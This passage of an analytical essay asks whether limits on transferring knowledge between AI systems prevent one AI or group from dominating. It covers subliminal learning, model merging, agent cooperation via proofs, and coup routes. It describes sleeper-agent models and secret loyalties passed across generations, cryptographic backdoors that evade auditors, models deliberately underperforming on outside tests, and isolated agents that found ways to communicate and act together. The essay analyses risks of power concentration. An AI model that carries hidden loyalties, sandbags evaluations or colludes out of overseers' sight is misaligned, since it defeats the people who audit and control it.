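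More arbitrary skills were harder to pass on. The same researchers taught a teacher model to imitate a small random network, which no model could have encountered before. The teacher captured 92 per cent of the variation in the network's outputs. Its student captured 38 per cent, not far above the 27 per cent that a straight-line formula achieves. The student needed the teacher's probabilities to do even that, since a student that saw only the teacher's words captured none of the variation.

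*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) tested how much the shared starting point matters. It used small models whose makers had varied the starting weights and the order of the training data, and measured how much more likely a student became to name the teacher's favourite animal.

| What teacher and student shared | Runs that beat every control | Median gain in those runs |
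|---|---|---|
| Everything (the same model) | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Starting weights only | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Data order only | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 points |

Unrelated models can thus pass on a preference, but only weakly. Other studies also find much less transfer between unrelated models than between related ones, though they disagree on whether unrelated models transfer anything. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) trained two student models on the same million number lists from a Qwen model. The Qwen student named cats in 57 to 80 per cent of its answers, and the Llama student in a few per cent. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found no transfer between Qwen and OLMo models in either direction.

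Nief and colleagues consider the effect fragile. It appeared when they trained a small add-on to the student's weights but disappeared when they trained all the weights, and it usually faded if the instructions at the start of a conversation differed from those used in training. Tang and colleagues did get transfer when training all the weights, though in a far smaller model. The channel exists, but a ruler could not rely on it to keep many AIs informed. It is more likely to spread a fault through related models without anyone noticing.

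### Merging weights

Merging combines the weights of several models with little or no further training. The obvious method, averaging the weights, can destroy knowledge that the models share. For example, two tiny networks can both compute x − y in different ways. In the first, neuron 1 holds x, neuron 2 holds y, and the output is neuron 1 minus neuron 2. In the second, neuron 1 holds y, neuron 2 holds x, and the output is neuron 2 minus neuron 1. Averaging the two networks makes both neurons hold (x + y)/2 and cancels the output weights to zero, so the merged network outputs 0 for every input.

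Reordering the second network's neurons before averaging would fix this. *Permutation-Based Pre-trained Model Merging via Reciprocal Orthogonality* (2026) describes conditions under which a similar reordering lets engineers combine large networks that started from different weights. The usual, simpler solution is to merge models that started from the same weights. Song and Zheng (2026) explain in *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* that this works much better because the models' neurons still correspond.

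Wang, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Model Merging Scaling Laws in Large Language Models*, tested 10,866 merged models with up to 72 billion parameters. For each size they trained nine specialists from one base model, in subjects from algebra to biology, and merged them in different combinations. The average error after merging k specialists followed a simple formula:

error = floor + A/(k + b)

A and b are constants for a given size of model, and b is small. If b is zero, merging five specialists gives 90 per cent of the improvement from merging all nine. Larger models merged more easily. But one team made all these specialists using one recipe. *A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models* (Hitit, Girrbach and Akata, 2025) tested six methods of merging models that different people had adapted for their own purposes. Only the oldest and simplest method reliably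 helped, and the gain was generally under 1 per cent.

The best results come from keeping the specialists partly separate. In *Train Separately, Merge Together*, Morrison, Adhikesaven and colleagues (2026) started with a 7-billion-parameter model and independently trained four specialists, in mathematics, programming, software tool use and safety. They then placed the specialists side by side in one larger model and trained a small router to set how much each contributes to each word. *FlexOlmo* (2025) had earlier joined modules trained on separate datasets in a similar way.

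| Model | Overall score |
|---|---|
| Original model | 31.3 |
| Specialists averaged, after long separate training | 6.5 |
| Specialists averaged, after shorter separate training | 36.9 |
| Specialists joined by a router | 49.1 |
| One model retrained on everything | 50.5 |

The joined model kept the specialists' skills almost intact. It scored 56.2 in mathematics, against 55.8 for the mathematics specialist, and 49.9 in programming, against 50.4 for the programming specialist. But even this method lost some ability in general conversation, where the score fell from 48.9 in the original model to 38.7.

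### Exchanging internal states

AI models can also exchange their working state instead of words. As a model reads, it stores a set of numbers for each word in a cache, which it uses when it writes. In *Cache-to-Cache*, Fu, Min and colleagues (2025) trained connectors that translate one small model's cache into a form another can use. The receiving models were 3.1 to 5.4 percentage points more accurate than when the models communicated in text, and answered about 2.5 times as fast on average.

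Three-quarters of the gain from connecting the receiver to a different model required no outside information. Averaged over four tests, the receiver scored 41.5 per cent with ordinary extra training, 46.4 per cent with a connector to a copy of itself, and 48.0 per cent with a connector to a different model.

Zhang and Emu (2026) found something similar in *Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?* Internal messages raised one model's score on a mathematics test by 15 points, but 8.3 of those points remained when the messages were swapped for ones about a different problem, so sending more bits evidently doesn't guarantee that the receiver uses them.

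Internal messages carry more real content when the sender knows something the receiver doesn't. In *Hidden Messages Between Diffusion Language Model Agents*, Gazzaev, Muravyov and colleagues (2026) gave two agents one fact each and asked questions that required both facts. The receiver answered 80.8 per cent of questions correctly with the correct message and 46.8 per cent with a message from another question.

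### Agents that write to each other

Most teams of AI agents still communicate in text. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* describes this as lossy, because each agent has to compress what it has seen into short messages. The study compared single agents with teams across 260 configurations, giving each the same tools and computing budget. A team with a central coordinator did 80.8 per cent better than a single agent on financial analysis, which splits easily into parts. Every kind of team did 39 to 70 per cent worse than a single agent on a planning game where each step depends on the last.

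Adding agents also tended to reduce performance when a single agent already succeeded more than about 45 per cent of the time. This threshold is rough, since the study's formula explained about 37 per cent of the variation in results. Agents working independently amplified errors 17.2-fold, but a coordinator that checked their work limited this to 4.4-fold. At least in teams this small, losing information in messages was a reason to use a central coordinator.

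*When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) reports that gains also leveled off or reversed in earlier studies as teams grew. Researchers blamed the cost of coordination, repeated work and a lack of variety among the agents. Exact copying makes the last two problems worse, because a thousand copies of one model are likely to produce the same ideas.

### Whether minds could share modules

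A bolder conjecture is that AIs will share skills the way programs share code libraries. Human brains exchange so little information with the outside world that each has to contain every skill its owner needs. An AI could instead load a module for chemistry or negotiation when it needed one and drop it afterwards. Separate AIs might then become collections of borrowed modules, and merge far more readily than people or companies can.

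Morrison and colleagues have shown part of this with specialist modules that engineers can add or replace without retraining the others. But all the modules came from one base model, only four were new, and the router needed some retraining for each change. The experiments didn't test moving a module directly from one developer's model into another's.

The conjecture also assumes that different AIs represent ideas similarly enough to read each other's internal states directly. The evidence for this is mixed. Fu and colleagues found that the raw caches of two models from the same family were far apart. A trained connector brought the larger model's cache into the range the smaller one uses, but the converted cache covered only part of that range. Each sender-receiver pair needs its own connector, so ten models would need 90 to all exchange caches with one another. According to *Beyond tokens*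 (2026), a survey of such methods, another kind of internal state can also be shared only between models with similar basic designs.

Better translation might remove these obstacles, but rivals could also load any module that every AI can load. The conjecture therefore does not show that modular minds would end up under one owner.

### Why easy transfer can help either side

Easy transfer of knowledge between AI systems helps a leader combine what its parts learn, but it also helps rivals catch up through leaks, publications and distillation. Difficult transfer slows the leader's internal learning but protects its lead.

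Suppose a leader has ten research teams and a rival has five, and each team makes one discovery a month. A share s of each discovery reaches every other team on the same side, and a share t reaches every team on the opposite side. Each month, each of the leader's teams gains 1 + 9s + 5t discoveries' worth of knowledge, and each of the rival's teams gains 1 + 4s + 10t. The leader's gain per team minus the rival's is therefore 5(s − t).

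| Share reaching own side (s) | Share reaching other side (t) | Gain per leader's team | Gain per rival's team |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 13.6 | 13.6 |
| 10% | 10% | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| 50% | 10% | 6.0 | 4.0 |
| 90% | 10% | 9.6 | 5.6 |

If knowledge passes between rivals as easily as it does within each organisation, both sides' teams learn equally fast, however much is lost in transfer. The leader still has twice as many teams, but that advantage doesn't come from transfer. The leader pulls further ahead only if knowledge moves more easily within its own organisation than to its rival. Lossy transfer therefore does not by itself favour many powers over one.

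AI probably raises s more than t at first. A developer can copy its own weights exactly, merge models that share a base and connect their caches, but outsiders can do none of this without the weights. These methods also give AI-run organisations an edge over human ones, whose members have to talk or write to each other.

However, distillation raises t. *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (2026) explains that developers worry about competitors replicating a model's abilities without paying to develop them. Developers can hide the model's reasoning, but *The Distillation Game* found that student models still learned a useful amount from summaries, though less than from full reasoning. To stop distillation completely, a developer has to stop selling access and lose the revenue that Hanson said a secretive project would forgo. Distillation can keep a rival close but is unlikely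 to put it ahead on its own, since student models usually remain weaker than their teachers.

A rival can close the gap at once by stealing the leader's model. The trillion-parameter model that crosses a data centre in 80 seconds would fit on a one-terabyte drive, or take 22 hours to upload over a home broadband line. The thief would get all the model's skills, but not the leader's chips or its next discoveries. A leader that conquered a rival could likewise take its model, along with any keys that protect it, and run both models without having to merge them.

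## Whether a dominant system would stay united

An AI that had defeated every rival would still consist of many parts in many places. If those parts came to act as separate agents with separate aims, power would be divided again. Some writers expect this because signals between the parts take time, and others because large powers tend to split from within.

### From local data to separate agents

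The argument from delay appears in *An argument for expecting distributed, multi-agent AI systems*, which its author sketched in 2021 and posted online later. Slightly condensed, it runs:

1. An AI at or above human level has to keep learning after its makers put it to work, because the world keeps changing.
2. Some of the data it needs exist only in particular places, as Hayek argued.
3. It therefore has to move data from where it collects them to where it processes them, which costs time and energy.
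4. No signal travels faster than light, so the AI will probably grow local centres that process and compress data before passing them on.
5. At any moment, different parts of the AI therefore know different things.
6. Parts that know different things become, in effect, different individuals, with their own goals and strategies.

The author does not consider the argument straightforwardly true, and expects some readers to accept everything except the last step. The author concedes that a single super-system might still exist in some sense, but argues that analysing it as many agents would be more useful for many purposes.

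Step 1 also has a possible gap, because a very capable AI might simulate the rest of the world instead of observing it. The sketch's answer, that modelling the world is an NP problem and so takes exponential time, is weak. Nobody has proved that any NP problem takes exponential time, and the refutations of October 2026 showed that 3-SAT, one of the hardest problems in NP, does not. A better answer is that a simulation needs accurate starting data and, because of chaos, soon diverges from reality unless it keeps receiving fresh data.

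### How long signals take

The table gives the shortest possible delays for a one-way message from Earth. The last column shows how long each delay would seem to a mind that thinks a million times faster than a person.

| Destination | Delay at light speed | Ticks of a 3-gigahertz processor | Delay as the fast mind experiences it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Far side of the Earth | 67 milliseconds | 200 million | 19 hours |
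| The Moon | 1.3 seconds | 3.8 billion | 15 days |
| Mars | 3 to 22 minutes | 540 billion to 4 trillion | 6 to 42 years |
| Nearest star | 4.2 years | 4 × 10¹⁷ | 4.2 million years |

Light moves about a third more slowly in glass than in a vacuum, so a message by optical fibre takes about 100 milliseconds to reach the far side of the Earth.

The number of processor ticks in these delays is a poor guide to whether a system can act as one. Light travels only 10 centimetres in a tick, so even the parts of one large circuit board have outdated information about each other, yet engineers still get thousands of chips to train a single model. Delay threatens unity when a distant part can do something irreversible before the centre finds out and responds.

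Human empires coped with much longer delays. In the age of sail, a letter from London took five or six months to reach Calcutta, and Spain ruled Mexico and Peru for about three centuries with orders that took months to arrive. Distance weakened these governments. Edmund Burke warned Parliament in 1775 that "seas roll, and months pass, between the order and the execution", and Britain lost thirteen American colonies soon afterwards. But an order sent by radio reaches Mars about ten thousand times faster than those letters reached Calcutta, and reaches even Neptune in about four hours.

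The comparison is less reassuring for a ruler that thinks very fast. To the mind in the table, Mars would seem more remote than Calcutta seemed to London, and a Martian outpost could do years' worth of thinking before an answer came back. But its factories and rockets would not speed up by the same factor. News of a revolt on Mars would reach Earth within minutes, while a spacecraft like today's would take about seven months. In the age of sail, news of a revolt travelled at the same speed as the rebel fleet. The centre would face the same seven-month delay in sending forces to Mars, unless it had already stationed some there.

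Distance does little to protect independence within the solar system and almost nothing on Earth, but it does protect it between stars. A message to the nearest star and its reply take eight and a half years, long enough for a colony there to arm itself before anyone at home hears of it. At far greater distances, the expansion of the universe permanently prevents contact between regions.

Distant colonies might still serve the same ends if they kept their original goals. They would then resemble one form of Bostrom's singleton, which is based on a shared moral code and has no ruler. But nobody could correct a colony whose goals had drifted.

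### Whether different information means different goals

The sketch's last step draws a conclusion about what the parts want from what they know. Economists have long studied groups, called teams, whose members know different things but want the same thing. For example, two lifeboat crews searching different stretches of coast have different information, but neither has a reason to deceive the other.

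The sketch's own account of unity also weakens the step. On this account, something is an individual if it acts with a unified purpose, and this unity comes from a shared fate. If food, poison or news that reaches one part soon affects the others, even selfish parts have a reason to coordinate. Individuality then comes in degrees, since one part might share safety-critical secrets with a second but only the weather forecast with a third. A delay of 67 milliseconds would hardly matter, on this account, if two data centres shared the same fate.

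The idea comes partly from *The Information Theory of Individuality* (2014), in which David Krakauer and colleagues treat an individual as a collection of parts that carries information from its own past into its future. *Individuality from information and intervention* (2026) points out that information alone can't distinguish two exact copies, because their content is the same. It therefore defines separation by intervention, which roughly means altering one copy and checking whether the other changes too. Two AIs can thus be separate even if they know exactly the same things, just as the lifeboat crews can form one team despite knowing different things.

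Goals are more likely to diverge if each part keeps adjusting its own weights as it learns, since networks that start identical can end up quite different. A ruler could prevent this by freezing the weights of distant parts, collecting their records, retraining one model at home and sending out the result, though the parts would adapt more slowly. This approach is practical even between planets. In April 2024 NASA's Psyche spacecraft sent test data by laser at 25 million bits per second from 226 million kilometres away, about the average distance to Mars. At that rate, a trillion-parameter model with one byte per parameter would take less than four days to send.

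The sketch's thought experiment shows what might happen without such control. An AI sends part of itself to a distant region of the universe, and both parts keep learning. When the distant part returns, each may suspect that the other has been plotting and therefore refuse to share sensitive information or merge.

A small amount of suspicion would be enough. Suppose merging with a loyal traveller is worth 1 unit to the AI at home, while merging with a traitor costs it 1,000. If p is the chance of treachery, merging pays only if:

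(1 − p) × 1 > p × 1,000

The AI should therefore refuse if it thinks the chance of treachery is above about 0.1 per cent. But it also has options that a human king would not have with a governor returning after ten years. It could quarantine the traveller, compare it with a saved copy, or accept its records and delete the rest.

### Palladium's argument from internal division

Palladium's *God Hates Singletons*, by the magazine's editor-at-large Wolf Tivy, argues that a ruler would fall apart even without long delays. Tivy thinks minds and states stay united only while they pursue narrow aims against outside resistance.

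His first reason is that when a set of values succeeds, it changes the world it was made for. Americans in the eighteenth century had a clear idea of liberty, he writes, but its meaning has since become ambiguous, partly because the idea succeeded. A superintelligence would transform the world much faster, so its own concepts would stop fitting the world sooner.

His second reason is that a large power has to divide its work. Armies, spy agencies, industries and cities each develop their own interests, even if they agree on ultimate values. Some disagreements also can't be resolved by thinking alone. To find out whether an industrial or a more ecological technology works better, a civilisation may have to build both, and the two sets of builders then compete for land and resources. A superintelligent dictator who tried to manage all this would either lose touch with it or take in so much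 of the conflict that his own mind became incoherent.

An outside enemy gives a system's factions a reason to cooperate. A singleton has no such enemy, so Tivy concludes that "taking over the world is fatal".

History gives this some support. Few enemies could threaten the Mongol Empire, but it broke into four parts after the Great Khan Möngke died in 1259 and his brothers fought over the succession. Rome destroyed its old rival Carthage in 146 BC, and the historian Sallust blamed the disorder that followed on the loss of a feared enemy. But Rome kept most of its provinces through a century of civil wars and added Gaul and Egypt. Its factions fought for control of the empire, and their fighting did not make the conquered peoples independent.

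The parts of an AI might also have fewer reasons for conflict than Roman generals did. A general had a family, a fortune and a career to protect, while a copy of a model may have only the goals its makers gave it. A closer comparison is the human body, whose trillions of cells cooperate for decades because they share almost the same genes and depend on the same body to survive. This cooperation can fail, as it does in cancer, so the body needs ways to find and destroy cancerous cells.

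Whether a system stays united depends heavily on what each part is trying to achieve. Suppose that moving some chips from an eastern data centre to a western one cuts the eastern centre's research output by 5 units and raises the western centre's by 8. Both centres will agree to the move if they want the highest total output, but if each wants only to maximise its own, the eastern centre will resist and may exaggerate its needs, as Soviet factory managers did. Tivy's factions could therefore arise in an AI whose designers rewarded each part for its own results.

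His point about values is a weaker argument against domination, because a ruler can stay in power while its idea of liberty changes. Tivy says values can be fairly stable when they come directly from a system's need to survive and spread, though he adds that even this stability often breaks down. His argument is therefore stronger against a singleton that serves a chosen ideal forever than against one that mainly wants to stay in power.

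### What the theorems on self-reference prove

Tivy also thinks mathematics may rule out lasting unity. He cites the halting problem, Gödel's incompleteness theorems, Löb's theorem and Tarski's theorem on truth, which he thinks suggest that no consistent system of calculation can fully model its own consequences.

Gödel's second incompleteness theorem is about formal systems, which consist of axioms and rules for proving statements from them. It shows that a consistent system containing ordinary arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency. Löb's theorem is more general. If □P means "the system can prove P", then:

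if the system proves □P → P, it also proves P

By Löb's theorem, the system can prove "if P is provable in the system, then P is true" (□P → P) only when it can already prove P. Gödel's theorem follows if P is the false statement 0 = 1. In that case, □P → P means that the system cannot prove 0 = 1, and is therefore consistent. A system that proved its own consistency would also prove 0 = 1, and so would be inconsistent.

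An AI that wants to build a better version of itself may be unable to prove that its successor's reasoning is sound. LessWrong's *Tiling Agents* describes a chain in which each agent creates a similar or slightly better one. Suppose each agent requires a proof that everything its successor proves will be true. A consistent agent cannot prove this in general for a successor that uses the same axioms. It could approve a successor with weaker axioms, but then the agents would lose reasoning power with each generation.

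Researchers have found several ways around this. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) discusses two ways to construct an endless chain of agents in which each can prove that it is justified in activating the next, and none falls below a fixed level of deductive power. It also suggests letting the second agent think but not act. For a self-modifying machine, this could mean limiting which parts of its code it may rewrite.

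The obstacle also depends on assumptions about the reasoner. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (Ahrenbach, 2024) shows that the most popular logics of knowledge and belief become contradictory when they describe reasoners who can think about self-referential sentences. Löb's theorem can be derived only if such a reasoner believes every theorem of the logic, believes whatever follows from its beliefs, and believes that it has each of those beliefs. Ahrenbach presents two logics that avoid the contradiction by dropping some standard axioms.

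Another solution is to replace certainty with probability. *Logical Induction* (2016) describes a reasoner that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and revises them as it thinks for longer. The paper proves that the reasoner comes to trust its future self. If it supposes that it will later consider a statement more than 95 per cent likely, it gives the statement a probability of at least about 95 per cent under that supposition, even if it otherwise thinks the statement unlikely. It also doesn't expect its later beliefs to err in any particular direction on balance, as *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) explains. These guarantees hold only in the long run, and the method needs an impractical amount of computation. The guarantees also cover beliefs and not values, so they don't solve Tivy's first problem.

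The other two theorems are less relevant to unity. Tarski proved that a sufficiently expressive formal language cannot define truth for its own sentences. Turing proved that no program can decide, for every possible program, whether that program will eventually stop. Neither result prevents proofs about particular programs. For example, Claude's proofs for open-source libraries established that specific test programs finish normally.

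These theorems limit what a system can prove about itself, and they apply equally to a ruler and its rivals. None of them implies that a system will split into factions. People and governments have never had a proof of their own consistency, yet some governments have lasted for centuries.

Tivy cites as further evidence the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, founded by Yudkowsky, which spent twenty years looking for provably stable agents and gave up. Some of this research continues, however. In *Seeking Collaborators*, Abram Demski asks for help making theorems about chains of agents realistic enough to guide the design of trustworthy systems. The problem is still open, and the institute's failure to solve it does not show that no solution exists.

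### Programs that read each other's code

Tivy mentions one way to hold an AI's parts together. If two parts could read each other's code, each might prove that the other would cooperate. Löb's theorem makes this plan work, although Tivy thinks the theorems on self-reference defeat it.

The standard test is the prisoner's dilemma. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (Critch, 2016) uses a version in which two players each get 2 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets nothing. Defecting earns a player one point more whatever the other does, so two selfish players who cannot influence each other both defect and get 1 point each.

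Programs that can read each other's code can do better. The simplest method is for a program to cooperate only with exact copies of itself. This is safe but fragile, because adding a comment to one copy makes the two defect against each other.

Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, studied a more flexible program called FairBot, which cooperates if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it. When FairBot meets another FairBot, each seems to be waiting for the other to go first. But let P be the statement that both cooperate:

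1. If the formal system can prove P, each program finds a proof that the other cooperates, so each cooperates and P is true.
2. The system can follow this reasoning, so it proves □P → P.
3. By Löb's theorem, the system proves P.
4. Both programs find the proof and cooperate.

Critch writes that he had seen dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists try this problem without hints, and all of them got it wrong at first.

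FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it, provided the formal system proves only true statements. The two programs don't need to be written in the same programming language or even use the same axioms. Barasz and colleagues also designed PrudentBot, which cooperates with FairBot and with copies of itself but defects against programs that cooperate with everyone.

Their result assumed that programs could search for proofs of any length. Critch extended it to programs that can search only for proofs up to a certain length, as real computers must. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) puts this theory into a form that the proof checker Lean can verify. It also studies programs that know only part of each other's code, such as which family of models an opponent belongs to. In its experiments, more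 transparency increased both the cooperation that selfish programs could sustain and the cooperation that emerged when more successful programs multiplied.

Self-reference therefore doesn't prevent an AI's parts from trusting one another, but the result itself doesn't favour a single ruler over many, because rivals who could read each other's code could use the same method to ally against the leader. An AI's parts can use the method more easily, since they can show each other their code without revealing secrets to an enemy.

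### Whether real AI systems cooperate with their copies

Reading code is harder in practice. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (2026) describes a 2013 tournament in which programs received each other's code before playing the prisoner's dilemma. Analysing the code was so unreliable that the top finishers ignored it.

Language models have since become fairly good at predicting a program's behaviour from its code. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) showed models the code of 239 strategies for a repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked whether each would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperated. The best model was right 88 per cent of the time with the strategies' names hidden, and 84 per cent of the time with every name in the code scrambled. When models wrote their own programs, those told to deceive used feints but did not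 score much better than their opponents.

These strategies were short programs, while an AI model consists of billions or trillions of numbers, and nobody can yet prove how such a model will behave in general. Exact copies can check that their weights match, so they could follow the simplest method, but only until one of them learns something new and its weights change.

Copies of a model may not treat one another as partners. *The AI in the Mirror* (2025) had models play a repeated game in which each player chooses how much to contribute to a common pool. When told they were playing against themselves, models instructed to pursue their own gain generally contributed more, while those instructed to pursue the common good contributed less. Llama 4 followed neither pattern consistently.

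Separate agents can also combine without orders from a ruler. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents from several models and had meant to keep them apart. In July 2026, about 1,200 of these agents found a way to communicate, and about 700 of them joined a common action, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

### How much unity domination requires

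Tivy's ideal ruler keeps the same values and acts as one rational agent forever. A singleton in Bostrom's sense needs much less unity, because it can block threats to its supremacy even while its parts disagree about almost everything else.

How much disunity it can survive depends on its lead. Suppose a leader has R times the strength of all its rivals combined. If internal quarrels use up a share of its strength, it remains ahead as long as that share is below 1 − 1/R. A faction that joins the rivals is more dangerous, because it weakens one side and strengthens the other. The two sides become equal when a share s of the leader's strength defects, where:

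(1 − s)R = 1 + sR, so s = (R − 1)/(2R)

| Leader's strength relative to all rivals | Share it can waste before rivals draw level | Share whose defection makes the sides equal |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 times | 9% | 5% |
| 1.5 times | 33% | 17% |
| 3 times | 67% | 33% |
| 10 times | 90% | 45% |

A leader only slightly ahead of its rivals needs almost perfect loyalty to win. One ten times as strong as its rivals can lose most of its strength to infighting, or see two-fifths of it defect to them, and still win. Internal division is therefore a much greater obstacle to gaining supremacy from a narrow lead than to keeping it after a decisive victory.

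A dominant system with no outside rivals can still lose its position if it splits into separate powers of similar strength. Small revolts are much more likely than a split on that scale. If a system has 1,000 parts and each has an independent 0.1 per cent chance of turning against it in a given year, the chance that at least one will do so is about 63 per cent. A centre that can isolate and replace a rebel part would survive many such revolts. The danger is greater when the parts are exact copies, because a flaw that turns one against the centre may turn hundreds at once.

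A split would not necessarily free anyone outside the system. At the Berlin Conference of 1884–85, competing European powers agreed on rules for claiming African territory, with no African representatives present. Tivy does not expect conflict among AIs to save humanity. He predicts an endless struggle between powerful new forms of life, and thinks that if general AI works, it will cause human extinction.

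## What follows for the concentration of power

If limits on information stopped any intelligence from becoming a singleton, the world would always contain at least two independent powers. That would have some value, because people could play one power off against another, and one ruler's mistakes wouldn't necessarily affect everyone. But it wouldn't follow that there would be more than two powers, or that any of them would treat the people under it well. Power, meaning control over people and resources, can be highly concentrated without a singleton.

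Economists have a simple way to measure concentration in a market. They square each firm's share, add up the squares and divide one by the total, which gives the number of equal firms that would be just as concentrated. By this measure, a world of 200 equally strong states has 200 powers. If two blocs have 45 per cent of the world's power each and a hundred small states share the rest equally, the number is:

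1 / (2 × 0.45² + 100 × 0.001²) ≈ 2.5

Neither world has a singleton, so the argument is compatible with both.

### Concentrated power without a singleton

Rivals can stay independent of each other and still jointly decide what everyone else may do. During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union together drafted the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, which recognises five nuclear powers and forbids its other members from acquiring nuclear weapons. Most countries joined willingly, but two dominant AI companies or governments could similarly agree to keep advanced chips from everyone else, whether or not the others consented.

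A dictatorship in one country doesn't require a singleton either. The Kim family has ruled North Korea since 1948, although all its neighbours are much stronger. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report on how a small group could use AI to seize power, argues that AI could make such rule last much longer. After a coup, the leader could replace human supporters, even the closest allies, with loyal AI systems that could pursue the leader's goals far into the future. If the country already led the world in AI, the plotters might go on to control other countries.

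People could also lose power to many AIs at once. A commenter on *The importance of open-source cryptography for Singleton prevention* imagined one AI whose only goal is making paperclips and another whose only goal is making stamps. Because the two products need mostly different materials, the AIs could agree to divide the world, and humans would be as badly off as under either one alone.

The loss could also be gradual and involve no hostile AI. If every company has to replace workers with AI to keep up with its competitors, companies stay independent while workers lose their bargaining power. Forethought compares this to the "resource curse", in which governments funded by oil instead of taxes become less accountable to their citizens. A government that could fund itself by taxing AI companies would have less reason to keep its citizens prosperous.

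### A country where every code holds

Suppose everyone in a country has perfect encryption on devices that nobody can hack, and the president orders the 20,000 soldiers in the capital to close parliament. One soldier in five obeys. The others agree over encrypted messages to resist, and the president cannot find out who is organising them. Workers produce 90 per cent of the country's output. Half of them go on strike, and the president gives up.

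Ten years later, robots that obey any order with the president's digital signature have replaced half the soldiers, and AI does most of the work. The president gives the same order.

| | First attempt | Second attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Soldiers and robots who obey | 4,000 | 12,000 |
| Soldiers who refuse | 16,000 | 8,000 |
| Workers' share of output | 90% | 10% |
| Output lost if half the workers strike | 45% | 5% |

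The soldiers and strikers plan just as secretly as before, but this time they lose. The president wins without reading a single message.

If r is the share of the force that consists of robots and c is the share of human soldiers who would obey, the president has a majority when:

r + c(1 − r) > ½, so r > (½ − c)/(1 − c)

If c is one in five, replacing 37.5 per cent of the force is enough. The real threshold may be lower, since Forethought notes that coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the plotters could keep other forces from intervening.

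Encryption mattered in the first attempt because it let people coordinate a refusal. But the power of a refusal depends on how much the ruler needs the people who refuse.

### Replacing the people rulers need

Even dictators have always needed soldiers, officials and workers, who can refuse orders. In August 1991, when hardliners tried to take over the Soviet Union, the elite Alpha unit refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed within days.

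Forethought does not expect AI systems to be slavishly loyal to leaders by default, because many people will insist that the systems obey the law. But leaders can use their authority to push for more loyalty. An AI company might train its AI engineers to follow any legal instruction, including unethical ones that help prepare a coup. An army rushing to match a rival might train robots to obey both the law and the head of state, without settling which comes first when they conflict. It is also hard to specify what a robot should do in a constitutional crisis, when courts, parliament and president disagree about what is legal.

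Secrecy barely affects this route because the ruler doesn't need to know what anyone is planning. Digital signatures do help slightly, by protecting orders to robots.

Lossy transfer does hinder the concentration of power at first. Nobody can train an AI to replace an official whose skills were never recorded. Loss also limits rulers today because every order passes through people who interpret it, delay it or leak it. AI would weaken both protections. Once one system has learned a job, its owner can copy it into every similar post, and the copies need not leak or delay orders. Knowledge would still be dispersed, as Hayek described, but among the ruler's own agents.

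### Hidden loyalties

A second route starts inside an AI company. If the company's engineers are AI systems that obey every instruction, its chief executive could order them to make the next generation of models secretly loyal to the executive. Each generation would build the same loyalty into the next, and eventually an army would unknowingly buy robots that had it. Forethought points out that researchers have already built "sleeper agents", models that hide their goals until they can act on them, although today's versions are basic and would be hard to put into a major product unnoticed.

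Premise 1 helps the would-be ruler here. If information is much easier to hide than to find, the same may be true of a loyalty. In 2022 Shafi Goldwasser and three colleagues proved a version of this for classifiers, programs that sort inputs into categories. Suppose a bank buys a model that approves or rejects loans. The model's maker can build in a backdoor that checks for a digital signature concealed in the least important digits of an application. Anyone with the secret key can add a signature and get a loan. An auditor who only submits test applications has practically no chance of discovering the backdoor, because that would require forging a signature. For one simple type of model, they also showed that even an auditor who can read all the weights cannot efficiently find the backdoor, assuming a certain mathematical problem is hard to solve.

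A lasting loyalty in an AI agent is much more complicated than a trigger in a loan program, so the proof doesn't rule out detecting one. But it does show that inspecting a finished model may not be enough. Forethought therefore wants auditors to see the training data, the training code and its change history, since an unusual training method may be easier to spot than its result.

Lossy transfer could hinder this route, because the loyalty has to pass from each generation of AI to the next. If each handover has a 90 per cent chance of success, the loyalty has only a 59 per cent chance of surviving five. But a loyal AI could test its successor and try again if the first attempt failed. With two independent tries at each handover, the chance of surviving all five rises to 95 per cent. Copying a model within a generation loses nothing, so a whole workforce can be made from copies of a single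 compromised model.

### Exclusive access to capabilities

In the third route, a few people get much better AI than everyone else and use it to gain power. This doesn't require AI in the army or the government. Forethought estimates that by 2030 an AI company could afford to run between one and ten billion copies of a system that matches human experts, if each copy used about as much computation as a human brain. Working around the clock, the copies would do the work of five to fifty billion people.

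With that workforce, a company could design and build weapons without thousands of employees who might alert the authorities. It could also hack the army's robots. If the same AI designed most of them, a few shared flaws might give the company control of the majority. Or plotters could take over the AI adviser that most officers use and have it tell them all at once that the coup already has the army's support.

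Secrecy helps this route more than it helps the other two. When Forethought wrote its report, companies did not have to disclose what their internal models could do, and a secretly loyal model could deliberately do badly on outsiders' tests. Encryption also protects the leading model from thieves who might otherwise release it publicly. Lossy transfer helps the plotters too, because rivals can't distill a model that its owner keeps for internal use.

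These plans could also backfire on the plotters. In a discussion of *AI-enabled coups* on LessWrong, a commenter argues that anyone who attempts such a coup has to trust AI to seize power and can't easily use people to check on it. An AI with its own goals could then keep the power for itself, so an attempted human coup may bring about an AI takeover.

### The withheld findings as a test case

Exclusive access can arise for good reasons. When Anthropic and OpenAI found weaknesses in internet cryptography, publishing them immediately would have helped attackers. Both companies say their new safeguards cover internal models as well as the ones they sell. This addresses one of Forethought's worries, that limits on dangerous capabilities may not apply to a company's own leaders, but outsiders cannot check how well the safeguards work.

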